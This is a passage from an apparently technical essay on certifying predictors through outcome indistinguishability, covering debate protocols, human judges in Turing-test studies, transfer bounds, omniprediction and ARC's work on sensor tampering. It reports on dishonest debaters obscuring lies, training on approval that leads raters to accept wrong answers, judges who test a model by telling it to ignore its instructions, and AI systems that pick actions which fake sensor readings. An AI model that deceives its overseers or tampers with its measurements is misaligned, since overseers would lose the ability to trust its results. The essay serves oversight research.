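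If a debater falsely claims that two thirds of the studies on a question support a conclusion and that a majority is enough, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies it cites, so the opponent has at least a 1/4 chance of drawing a misreported one. Over five rounds with ρ = 4, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 3,070 repetitions raise it to 95%. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every branch would take 9.5 billion answers from the judge.

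This protocol works for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. It doesn't use outcome indistinguishability, because the opponent never has to estimate which subclaims are true. Indistinguishability was therefore one way to deal with obfuscated arguments in stable problems, but it isn't necessary.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions. For any checker that asks her m questions in a debate of d rounds, some alternative set of answers would reverse the conclusion, but the checker could distinguish it from the original set with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and 100 questions, this advantage is less than 0.1. To be right at least 90% of the time with either set of answers in the same debate, the checker needs at least 820 questions. The bound applies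 when ρ is at least 4 at every step and no two branches end in the same question.

### Missing experiments

There appear to be no published experiments with prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues' October 2026 review of related work lists tests of simpler debates between language models. It also mentions a debate-like method for training models to write mathematical proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

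In the 2025 discussion, Irving wrote that experiments since Barnes's had lacked the power to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted studies in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question, and which measure whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. Jacob Pfau suggested a data set in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem, and only the debaters can read the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different, equally valid proof, so the judge would have to decide which one a textbook would be likely to use. Pfau added that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

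## Do real human overseers behave like any fixed class of tests?

A certificate applies to a test class fixed in advance, so it covers a human overseer only if that class contains every test she will run. She may run different tests next year, another overseer may run different ones today, and a predictor trained to please her may change what she looks for. The certificate still covers the new tests as long as they belong to the class. A change in an overseer's accuracy doesn't show that the class was wrong, because the same test can have a large advantage against one predictor and none against another.

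### From yes/no outcomes to generated text

Most measurements of people as distinguishers concern text or images, so the guarantee has to extend beyond yes/no outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, do this for several kinds of outcome, including the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The case x is the text so far, and the model gives each token j in its vocabulary a probability μⱼ(x). A test gives each possible next token a score hⱼ(x). Its advantage is the difference between the average score of the real tokens and that of tokens drawn from the model:

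| E[ Σⱼ hⱼ(x)(1[y = j] − μⱼ(x)) ] |,

where 1[y = j] is 1 if the real token is j and 0 otherwise. With only two tokens, yes and no, this is the weight identity from the first section, with w equal to the score for yes minus the score for no.

In one example, the scores are weighted sums of features that a frozen language model computes from the text so far. If the feature vector and the test's weight vector each have length at most 1, the algorithm keeps the average advantage below 4/√T after T tokens, or 0.01 after 160,000 tokens. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tokens, but the tests must belong to a class fixed at the start.

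A human judge usually reads a whole text, so small errors per token can add up. If the class contains a test that lets the model finish the text and then asks for the judge's verdict, a per-token bound of ε limits her advantage on a text of n tokens to at most nε, which guarantees very little for a long text.

We can also treat the whole text as a single outcome. The judge's advantage is then the difference between how often she labels human texts as human and how often she labels generated texts as human. Experiments can measure this difference directly.

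### What accuracy says about advantage

Suppose humans wrote half of the texts in an experiment and a model generated the other half. If a judge labels a fraction h of the human texts and a fraction g of the generated texts as human, her accuracy is a = (h + 1 − g)/2. Her advantage, h − g, therefore equals 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 55% is an advantage of 0.10. The same formula applies if she sees one text of each kind and has to say which is which.

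Published results don't always make this figure obvious. According to *Who are you?* (2026), judges in an earlier Turing test took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games and real people for human in 66%, so their advantage was about 0.16. The 49.7% alone would look like guessing. In a much larger online game, more than 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly in 68% of two-minute chats, an advantage of 0.36 if half of the partners were bots.

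More recent studies varied in design. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose the human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar game in Finnish, with 36 judges and no time limit. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, and asked them to pick either the human answer or the AI's. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, had 254 Czech speakers compare passages of about 100 words. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to label articles one at a time. Five of the nine, the "experts", often used language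 models for writing.

| Study | What the judges faced | Result | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 77% correct | 0.54 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 told to play a certain kind of person | 27% correct | −0.46 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided | 0.03 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4 (pick the AI / pick the human) | d′ = 1.36 / 1.10 | about 0.5 / 0.4 |
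| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 (pick the AI / pick the human) | d′ = 0.77 / 0.27 | about 0.3 / 0.1 |
| Milička and colleagues | GPT-4o, no feedback | 55.4% correct | 0.11 |
| Russell and colleagues | GPT-4o, nonexperts | caught 57%, false alarms 52% | 0.05 |
| Russell and colleagues | GPT-4o, experts | caught 93%, false alarms 3% | 0.89 |

The measure d′ describes how well people tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer. It converts only roughly to a distinguishing advantage.

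A minus sign means that the judges were wrong more often than right. GPT-4.5 easily passed by Turing's standard, since judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, but it failed the indistinguishability test because the definition takes the absolute value of the advantage, and 0.46 is large. The judges could tell the two apart but usually mislabeled them, so anyone who knew this could reverse their verdicts.

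The Finnish result is much closer to zero but much less certain. With 36 judges, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a criterion that is easier to meet in a smaller study. A certificate at ε = 0.05 would need far more games.

### Tests that people could run but seldom do

These averages describe the tests that people happened to choose, so they can fall well below the advantage of the best test a person could run. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games. The most accurate judges were the few who said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions.

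The Finnish average also combines tests that helped judges with tests that misled them. Segersven and Henttonen classified 178 rounds of question and answer by how the judge had decided, then subtracted the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones. The difference was −0.35 when judges relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model wrote it fluently. It was 0.14 when they looked for a personal self, such as memories or tastes, and 0.29 when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though the last figure comes from only 24 rounds.

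Zhao and colleagues measured how much the judges missed. They described each answer by twelve features, including its length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy, and fitted a weighted sum of these to predict which answer was human. This sum identified the human answer in 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. Its advantage on the GPT-5 pairs was therefore 0.85, while the people who judged those pairs had an advantage of about 0.1 to 0.3.

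A person could apply much of such a rule if somebody told her to count typing errors and punctuation marks. So if the class includes only the tests people apply unprompted, it may stop covering what they do once a newspaper prints a list of telltale signs. Including every test they could apply with instructions is safer, but that class is much larger and nobody knows its limits.

### Metamers and coin flips

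Colour vision comes closest to a fixed class of tests. Most people have three kinds of cone cell in the eye, and each kind responds to a weighted sum of a light's energy at different wavelengths. Two physically different lights that produce the same three responses look the same, and are called metamers. For example, a screen has no yellow light source, but it can mix red and green light into a colour the eye can't tell from yellow light. The three cone responses play the role of the features φ(x) in the section on weaker models, and any test a person performs by looking at the colour is a function of them.

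These tests hardly change from day to day, and they are similar enough across people that industry still uses a standard observer defined in 1931 from measurements of 17 people. But some people have only two working kinds of cone, the lens of the eye yellows with age, and lights that match for one person may look slightly different to another. A prism can also distinguish the screen's yellow from real yellow, so the class includes only people without instruments.

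Metamers for whole scenes are less stable. In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli made pictures that shared certain local averages but differed greatly outside the centre of gaze. People who saw them for a fifth of a second could not tell them apart. In later experiments, people could often tell such a picture from the original photograph. The tests people apply therefore depend on which pictures they compare, even when the eye and the viewing time stay the same.

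Judgements of randomness also follow a regular pattern, but a mistaken one. People tend to find a series of coin flips most random when it switches between heads and tails about 60% of the time, though a fair coin switches half the time. Suppose someone calls a series of 20 flips random if it has at least 11 switches. She accepts 32% of series from a fair coin and 67% of those from a process that switches 60% of the time. Her advantage is about 0.34, but in the wrong direction, like that of the judges who preferred GPT-4.5 to people. A shared misconception can serve as a fixed test, and a class should contain it, but people may not keep applying that test because they can learn that they are wrong.

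### Practice, time and fatigue

In a study by Milička and colleagues, less than an hour's worth of labelled examples changed the tests people applied, while repetition without feedback changed them little. Half of the participants learned after each of about 20 pairs whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, an advantage of 0.30 compared with 0.11 for the others, and their odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. Without feedback, accuracy showed no clear trend, some participants were wrong nearly every time, and those who felt most certain did worse than chance.

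People may also learn from exposure outside the laboratory. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones and GPT-5's were not, yet people judging GPT-5 still treated length as a sign of AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they were using a rule learned from older models. When asked to pick out the AI, frequent chatbot users relied instead on punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish its answers from human ones. These users may differ from other people in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of learning than the Czech experiment.

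The effect of time is less clear. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how long people saw an image in an experiment with 50,444 participants. People recognised 77% of AI images after five seconds and 82% after twenty. If they did not also mistake more real photographs for AI images, their advantage rose by 0.05.

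Studies of text conversations give mixed results on whether more time helps people tell humans from language models. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. But the Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and accuracy was near chance. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people identified human group discussions with 61% accuracy, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect. These studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time.

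Fatigue is less of a threat to a certificate. Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within half an hour. But a tired reviewer who misses things at random has a smaller distinguishing advantage than a fresh one, so a certificate that covers her when she is alert also covers her when she is tired. Her fatigue is still a problem for anyone who relies on her verdicts.

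### Differences between people

Jones and Bergen ran the same experiment with university students and with paid online participants. When Meta's Llama-3.1 played a persona, the students chose the real person 55% of the time and the online participants 35%, so their advantages were 0.09 and −0.29. Without the persona, the advantages were 0.47 and 0.06. The prompts differed slightly between the two groups, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

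Even people with similar experience can rely on different tests. One of the experts hired by Russell and colleagues caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none when o1-Pro had instructions to write more like a person. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Another expert caught every o1-Pro article, with or without those instructions.

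This variation is compatible with a fixed class if the class contains the tests of every person who might check. But a developer can't calibrate the class on one group and apply the certificate to another. A developer who measured only the nonexperts would have found an advantage of 0.05 and might have concluded that people can't recognise GPT-4o's text.

### When the predictor adapts to its raters

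A developer can also select outputs that fool people. Kamali and colleagues did this deliberately, generating more than 3,000 images and keeping 450 that did not look fake at first glance. Training on human approval has a similar effect when raters can't fully check an answer, because it rewards whatever convinces them. Experiments have found that such training can make raters accept more wrong answers, even when the questions and the time allowed stay the same.

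A fixed class can accommodate much of this. If a persuasive answer misleads a rater, her verdict is still a function of the question and the answer, and the class can contain that function. Her tests may have lost their distinguishing advantage, in which case the certificate would be correct but would not be evidence that the answers are right.

Influence that lasts from one case to the next is harder to represent. A rater may check less carefully after fifty friendly and correct answers, and may check everything after one bad mistake. Her verdict then depends on earlier outputs as well as the current case. This makes her a test that reads many cases, so the certificate for single cases limits her advantage only through the weaker bounds for such tests.

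### Formal repairs

One repair is to let the tests change over time. Suppose there are a million possible tests, and a reviewer may switch from one to another at most ten times while working through the records. By the calculation used earlier for named subgroups, about 6 million records are enough to estimate the average advantage of every such sequence to within 0.01, compared with 350,000 if she never switches. Allowing for switches among known tests is therefore practical. But a reviewer who learns that a model overuses certain words may start to run a test that is not among the million.

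Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, that indistinguishability guarantees weaken when the judge is inconsistent. They let any system act as the judge in a conversation and prove a theorem about chains of imitation. Suppose a judge is right at most 51% of the time when a new model imitates an old one, and at most 51% when the old model imitates a person. If there is a 99% chance that she uses the same approach in both comparisons, she can be right at most 52.5% of the time when the new model imitates a person. At 80% the limit rises to about 65%, and at 50% the theorem guarantees nothing. Their experiments used nine language models, so the results don't show how consistent people are.

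Randomized tests can represent a reviewer's moods and lapses, which any class of fixed tests already covers, as the section on small circuits explained. But randomized tests can't represent a reviewer who improves beyond all the tests in the class.

A third approach is to learn a model of the rater from her past verdicts. Zhao and colleagues fitted weighted sums of twelve features to people's choices. These sums predicted the choices, so the features capture part of what people respond to. But each participant made only one judgement, so the weights describe the group rather than any one person. The weights for GPT-4 also would not have suited the people who judged GPT-5.

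Asking raters what they look for is even less reliable. When people tried to pick out GPT-5's answers, the features they mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices no better than chance. Russell and colleagues turned their experts' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. With the guidebook and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o caught all the articles in the three easier sets, with false-alarm rates of 10% to 17%. It caught 3% of the articles that o1-Pro had written to seem human, while a majority vote of the experts caught them all. The explanations evidently left out much of the experts' skill.

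If the overseers are several people, the class can be the union of their tests, which covers each person working alone. A panel that votes can do better than its best member. Over all 300 articles, the best of the same experts had an advantage of 0.92, while their majority vote made only one mistake and had an advantage of 0.99. The gain can be much larger when every rater is weak. If 101 raters were each right 52.5% of the time and their errors were independent, each would have an advantage of 0.05 and their majority vote almost 0.4. Real raters share misconceptions, so they gain less from voting, but a certificate for a panel still has to include the vote as a separate test.

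Finally, one can treat a person and her tools as one larger checker, which is unavoidable if she has a good detector. When GPT-5 judged the same pairs as the people, it reached a d′ of about 2, an advantage of at least roughly 0.7, although half of the answers were its own. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles, with 2% false alarms. The test class for the combined checker has to contain everything the tool can compute and the ways its user might overrule it. A tool about as capable as the predictor makes this class very large, and each new version of the tool may require a new certificate.

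### Asking what the overseer knows

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, has suggested a standard that doesn't require a list of human tests. An overseer meets it if she knows everything that a computation knows, which roughly means that learning what the computation believes would give her no reason to change her own beliefs.

For yes/no outcomes, this reverses the roles of predictor and checker. Let y be the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), q(x) the overseer's probability of yes, and p(x) the model's. The tests now use the model's computations to detect errors in the overseer's predictions, y − q(x). Suppose she gives every case in some set a probability of 70%, while the model gives half of them 90% and the other half 50%. If the model's probabilities match the outcome frequencies, a test with weight +1 on the first half and −1 on the second has an advantage of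 0.2 against her, so the model's distinction contains information her predictions lack. If 70% of the cases in each half end in yes, the distinction adds no information.

She can meet this standard without understanding how the model works. Christiano's example is linear regression. Fitting a line to data is much easier than choosing its coefficients by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

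The standard removes the need to forecast how people will behave, but it requires far more of them. An unaided overseer fails it whenever the model can improve on her predictions, which is often the reason for building the model. Christiano therefore has in mind an overseer with AI assistance. Somebody must also decide which functions of the model's internal activations count as things it knows, which is again a choice of class. Where no outcomes are available, nobody can compute the overseer's errors, and the standard depends on an account of what a computation believes, which researchers have yet to settle.

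## What does a certificate guarantee when the class fits the checker only roughly?

No test class matches a real checker exactly. A doctor's judgement may only roughly follow a rule about age, and people's tests change with practice, as the last section explained. A certificate still limits what such a checker can detect, as long as her test is close enough to some test in the class.

### The transfer bound

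Let v be the weight of the checker's test and w the weight of a test in the class. Suppose they differ by at most τ on average, so that E|v(x) − w(x)| ≤ τ. If the predictor is outcome indistinguishable for the class at ε, the checker's advantage is at most ε + τ.

To prove this, write v as w + (v − w) in the weight identity:

|E[v(p\* − p)]| ≤ |E[w(p\* − p)]| + E[|v − w|·|p\* − p|] ≤ ε + τ.

The first term is the advantage of a test in the class, so it is at most ε. The second is at most τ because p\* and p never differ by more than 1.

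For example, suppose the class contains the test "over 65 and the outcome is yes", and the certificate holds at ε = 0.02. A doctor applies the same test but also accepts "yes" outcomes for some frail younger patients, who make up 5% of all patients. Then τ = 0.05, and her advantage is at most 0.07. If she instead differed from the test by accepting "no" where it accepts "yes", again for 5% of all patients, the weights would differ by 2 on those patients, and τ would be 0.10.

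An auditor can estimate τ by showing the doctor each file twice, once with each outcome, and comparing the difference between her verdicts with w(x). If her verdicts vary at random, some of that variation counts as disagreement, so the estimate is too high on average, which is safer than too low. But the files must come from the distribution named in the certificate, and a τ measured this year may be too small next year.

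The bound allows for the worst case, in which the predictor is completely wrong exactly where the doctor departs from the class. An accurate predictor can't be that wrong there, so a tighter bound applies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most the root mean square of v − w times that of p\* − p. For the doctor, the first factor is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the predictor's mean squared error on recorded outcomes is 0.01, the second factor is at most 0.1. The limit on her advantage then falls from 0.07 to about 0.042.

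### Why the bound fails for side information

In the example of the 1,000 patients with identical records, 300 die and half look ill. The doctor's test "looks ill and died" has weight 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. A function of the records must give all 1,000 the same weight, so it differs from hers by at least 1/2 on average. The best possible bound is therefore ε + 0.5, and enlarging the class cannot lower it, although her actual advantage is 0.10.

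Improving the predictor doesn't remove the doctor's advantage either. If the predictor equals p\*, a checker who uses only the records has no advantage, however badly the class fits her, but the doctor still has one.

The simulation with two group attributes in *Multicalibration Boosting* shows the same limit for the auditor. When the researchers withheld both attributes from it, its corrections hardly reduced the average errors within the groups, even when it could fit flexible trees. Letting it correct each group separately usually helped, even if it only added a constant to the predictions.

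### The classes compared on one example

In the XOR example, the outcome is yes when a and b differ, and the predictor always outputs 1/2. The table gives the largest advantage of any test that accepts when the case is in a subgroup and the outcome is yes.

| Subgroups in the class | Largest advantage | What a certificate at that level means |
|---|---|---|
| Named subgroups that fix one feature | 0 | Predictions are right on average among cases that share the value of any one feature |
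| Subgroups that fix two features | 1/8 | In each subgroup, its share of cases times its average error is at most 1/8 |
| Subgroups that a small circuit can pick out | 1/4 | The same product is at most 1/4 in every subgroup that a few gates can compute |
| Subgroups based on a weaker model that computes only a and c | 0 | Errors average out among cases with the same features in the weaker model |

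A circuit that may also accept some "no" outcomes reaches 1/2, with the test that the outcome equals a XOR b.

Suppose the checker accepts when a XOR b = 1 and the outcome is yes. The certificate for single features holds at ε = 0, but her weight differs from every function of one feature by 1/2 on average. The transfer bound therefore guarantees only that her advantage is at most 1/2, when it is actually 1/4. The weaker model's certificate gives the same bound, because the model sees only a and c, and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever their values.

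The class of pairs gives a better bound because her subgroup combines two of its members, the cases with a = 1 and b = 0 and those with a = 0 and b = 1. Each has an advantage of 1/8, so hers is at most 1/4, which is what she achieves. In general, if a checker's weight is the sum of k weights from the class, her advantage is at most kε. A class can therefore bound the advantage of a checker whose test resembles none of its members, if a sum of a few members approximates her test.

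### Errors that any class permits

Suppose a predictor is exactly right for 99% of patients but assigns zero risk to the other 1%, all of whom will have the complication. Its average error is 0.01, and no test can have a larger advantage than that, so it passes at ε = 0.02 even against the class of all tests. To detect the error, an auditor needs both a smaller ε and a class with tests that can pick out the affected patients.

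With a limited class, a passing predictor can also be far from p\* everywhere, as the predictor that always outputs 1/2 is.

### When the cases change

A certificate covers one distribution of cases. Suppose a hospital wants to use it for a different population, and r(x) is the factor by which a case x is more common there. If patients with the same records have the same risk in both places, a test's advantage at the new hospital is

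| E[ r(x)w(x)(p\*(x) − p(x)) ] |,

where the average is over the original population. The original class must therefore cover the weight r(x)w(x), as well as w(x).

For example, suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes. Then r is 3 for older patients and 1/2 for younger ones. If the class contains the test restricted to each age group, the advantage at the new hospital is at most 3ε + ε/2, or 0.035 at ε = 0.01. If a clinic treats only one group from the class, and that group made up 5% of the original population, the bound on the average error there is ε/0.05, or 0.2.

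*Multicalibration Boosting* proves a more general theorem of this kind. When the class can express the factor r only approximately, the bound grows with the approximation error, much as the transfer bound grows with τ.

The certificate can guarantee nothing when someone chooses the cases. In the XOR example, if a person submits only cases in which a and b differ, every outcome is yes, and the advantage of the test that accepts any "yes" rises from 0 to 1/2. Submitting only the 1% of patients that the other predictor gets wrong would raise a test's advantage from 0.01 to 1.

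The risk for a given record may change as well. *Beyond reweighting* studied projects in which many sites repeated the same experiments. The relation between features and outcomes shifted noticeably from site to site, even though the experimenters tried to keep conditions the same. The observed shift in the features predicted the size of this shift, though the paper limits that conclusion to data collected in similar ways. If the true risks at a new hospital differ from the old ones by 0.03 on average, the bound must increase by up to 0.03.

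### What a certificate gives a decision-maker

People usually use predictions to make decisions, and they differ in which mistakes harm them most. Gopalan and Hu use the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her loss is 0.1 if she carries it on a dry day and 0.9 if she gets caught in the rain without it. If the forecast gives the true probability of rain, she should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. Someone planning an outdoor party would need a different cutoff.

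An omnipredictor is one predictor that serves many such people. Let L be a family of losses and C a class of decision rules. For each loss ℓ in L, let k(p(x)) be the action that would be best if p(x) were the true probability. The predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in L and every rule c in C,

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

For any loss in the family, no rule from C can do better by more than ε, even one chosen for that loss alone.

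Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, derived this guarantee from tests built out of losses. Each test computes

u = ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x))),

which is how much more the rule c costs than acting on the prediction. The test's advantage is the difference between the average of u on real outcomes and its average on drawn ones. On drawn outcomes, p gives the true probabilities, so acting on it is the best policy and the average of u can't be negative. If the advantage is at most ε, the average on real outcomes is at least −ε, so c can beat the predictor by at most ε.

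For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on 70% of days and a 50% chance on the rest. A person leaves her umbrella at home on the 5% days, and we compare her average daily loss with what it would be if she always carried it. If rain is drawn from the forecasts, always carrying it raises her loss by 0.035. But if it really rains on 15% of the days forecast at 5%, always carrying it lowers her loss by 0.035. The test's advantage is the difference between these results, 0.07, and following the forecast was worse for her than always carrying the umbrella.

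This requirement, called loss outcome indistinguishability, follows from two simpler ones. The average loss from acting on the predictions must be about the same for real and drawn outcomes, which calibration guarantees. The average loss of each rule must also be about the same for both, which is multiaccuracy for the functions ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)). For the umbrella, this function is −0.1 when the rule says to carry it and 0.9 when it doesn't.

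Calibration plus multiaccuracy for C is enough for every bounded loss if the rules in C give yes/no answers, and for the losses used in linear and logistic regression whatever values the rules take. It also takes much less computation to achieve than multicalibration. If the weak learner returns functions with a correlation of 0.1, the algorithm needs at most on the order of 100 calls to it. The best bound that Gopalan and colleagues knew for multicalibration to within 0.1 was on the order of a million calls.

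A rough fit weakens the guarantee only slightly here. Suppose a doctor has her own rule for admitting patients, and some rule in C agrees with it for 95% of them. If losses lie between 0 and 1, her average loss from acting on the predictor is at most ε + 0.05 higher than from following her own rule. This bound can fail if her rule depends on how patients look, because C may then contain no rule close to hers.

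The developer also doesn't have to know the exact loss in advance. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (2024) shows that combinations of about 1/ε^(2/3) basis functions can approximate, to within ε, every convex function with limited slope on the interval from 0 to 1. That is about 22 functions at ε = 0.01, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar approximation for all losses with limited slope, convex or not. Such approximations can reduce an infinite family of losses to a finite list of tests. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows how to learn a deterministic predictor that passes every test in any given finite list, provided the tests are bounded and take the case and the prediction as input.

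These guarantees average over the whole population, so they may offer little to a decision-maker who sees only one kind of patient. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends omniprediction to groups as well as losses. On a group that makes up a share P of the population, the predictor's excess loss is at most ε/√P. At ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 for a quarter of the population and 0.1 for a group of 1%. The guarantee is weaker for small groups because a random sample contains few of their members. The predictor needs on the order of 1/ε³ records, or 1/ε² if it may randomize, apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the groups and rules.

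### Good decisions without a certificate

In October 2026, *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* used one separation and one equivalence to answer whether a predictor has to pass any tests for outcome indistinguishability to be good for decisions.

An omnipredictor doesn't even have to be right on average. In the XOR example, the predictor that always outputs 1/2 is an omnipredictor relative to all rules that read one feature, because such rules can't predict the outcome at all. Raising its prediction to 1 wherever a and b differ brings it closer to the truth on half of the cases and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving a prediction towards the true probability never increases the expected loss of acting on it, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is 3/4, while only half of the outcomes are yes, so the test that accepts every "yes" has an advantage of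 1/4.

The original predictor passed this test perfectly. A predictor can therefore lose its certificate by becoming strictly more accurate, and one that fails the test isn't necessarily worse for decisions than one that passes.

The equivalence concerns the stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability. The 2022 paper showed that multiaccuracy and a form of calibration are together sufficient for it, and the 2026 paper proves that both are also necessary under mild conditions. The proof uses a neutral action, whose loss is the same whether the outcome is yes or no, such as predicting 0.5 under squared loss. If C contains the rule "always take the neutral action", that rule's loss is the same for real and drawn outcomes. Any advantage of the corresponding test must then come from acting on the predictions, so a bound of α on all the tests also bounds the calibration part by α. Subtracting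 this part from the other tests bounds the multiaccuracy part by 2α.

The umbrella loss has no neutral action, but charging 0.1 extra on every rainy day makes carrying the umbrella one, without changing any decision.

There are therefore more omnipredictors than predictors that pass the loss tests. The 2026 paper suggests that algorithms that aim for the stronger property, passing the tests, may do more work than good decisions require. That property is still the relevant one for a checker who wants to know whether the predictions match reality.

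### Outcomes that look right for the wrong reason

All these guarantees concern only the recorded outcome. Suppose the outcome is yes when a camera shows happy people. The people may be happy, or someone may have fed the camera a false picture. A predictor that gives yes a high probability in both cases is right about the recording both times. It may equal p\* exactly, in which case no test of recorded outcomes has any advantage, even with access to the predictor's code.

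*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers what happens when an AI system uses such a predictor to choose actions. If tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the real goal, a search for actions with good predicted readings may select tampering.

ARC uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to illustrate the problem. The test checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n, where n is the number being tested and a is a smaller number chosen at random. Primes pass for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so fewer than 1% of the numbers that always pass are composite. But if someone searches this range for a multiple of 7 greater than 7 that always passes, every result will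 be a Carmichael number, because no such multiple is prime.

The search changes the distribution of cases, as in the examples where someone chose them. Even if the auditor could learn the truth about a random sample of cases, she might find tampering in so few that the predictor still passed at ε = 0.02. Yet most of the actions the system selects could involve tampering.

ARC hoped that the two mechanisms would leave different traces in the predictor's internal computations, so that an efficient procedure could tell them apart. It knew of no clear example where this is impossible. Even for primes, better tests exist that reject Carmichael numbers. But there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one, so a training process might find only the Fermat test. In the essay, ARC gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient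 to rule out tampering.

Another approach is to add many independent sensors and define the outcome as their combined readings, so that faking all the readings becomes harder than doing the task. A certificate for the combined readings would then be better evidence about the world. ARC thinks this could plausibly work for a time, but fears a situation in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only the defenders' physical advantage stops them.
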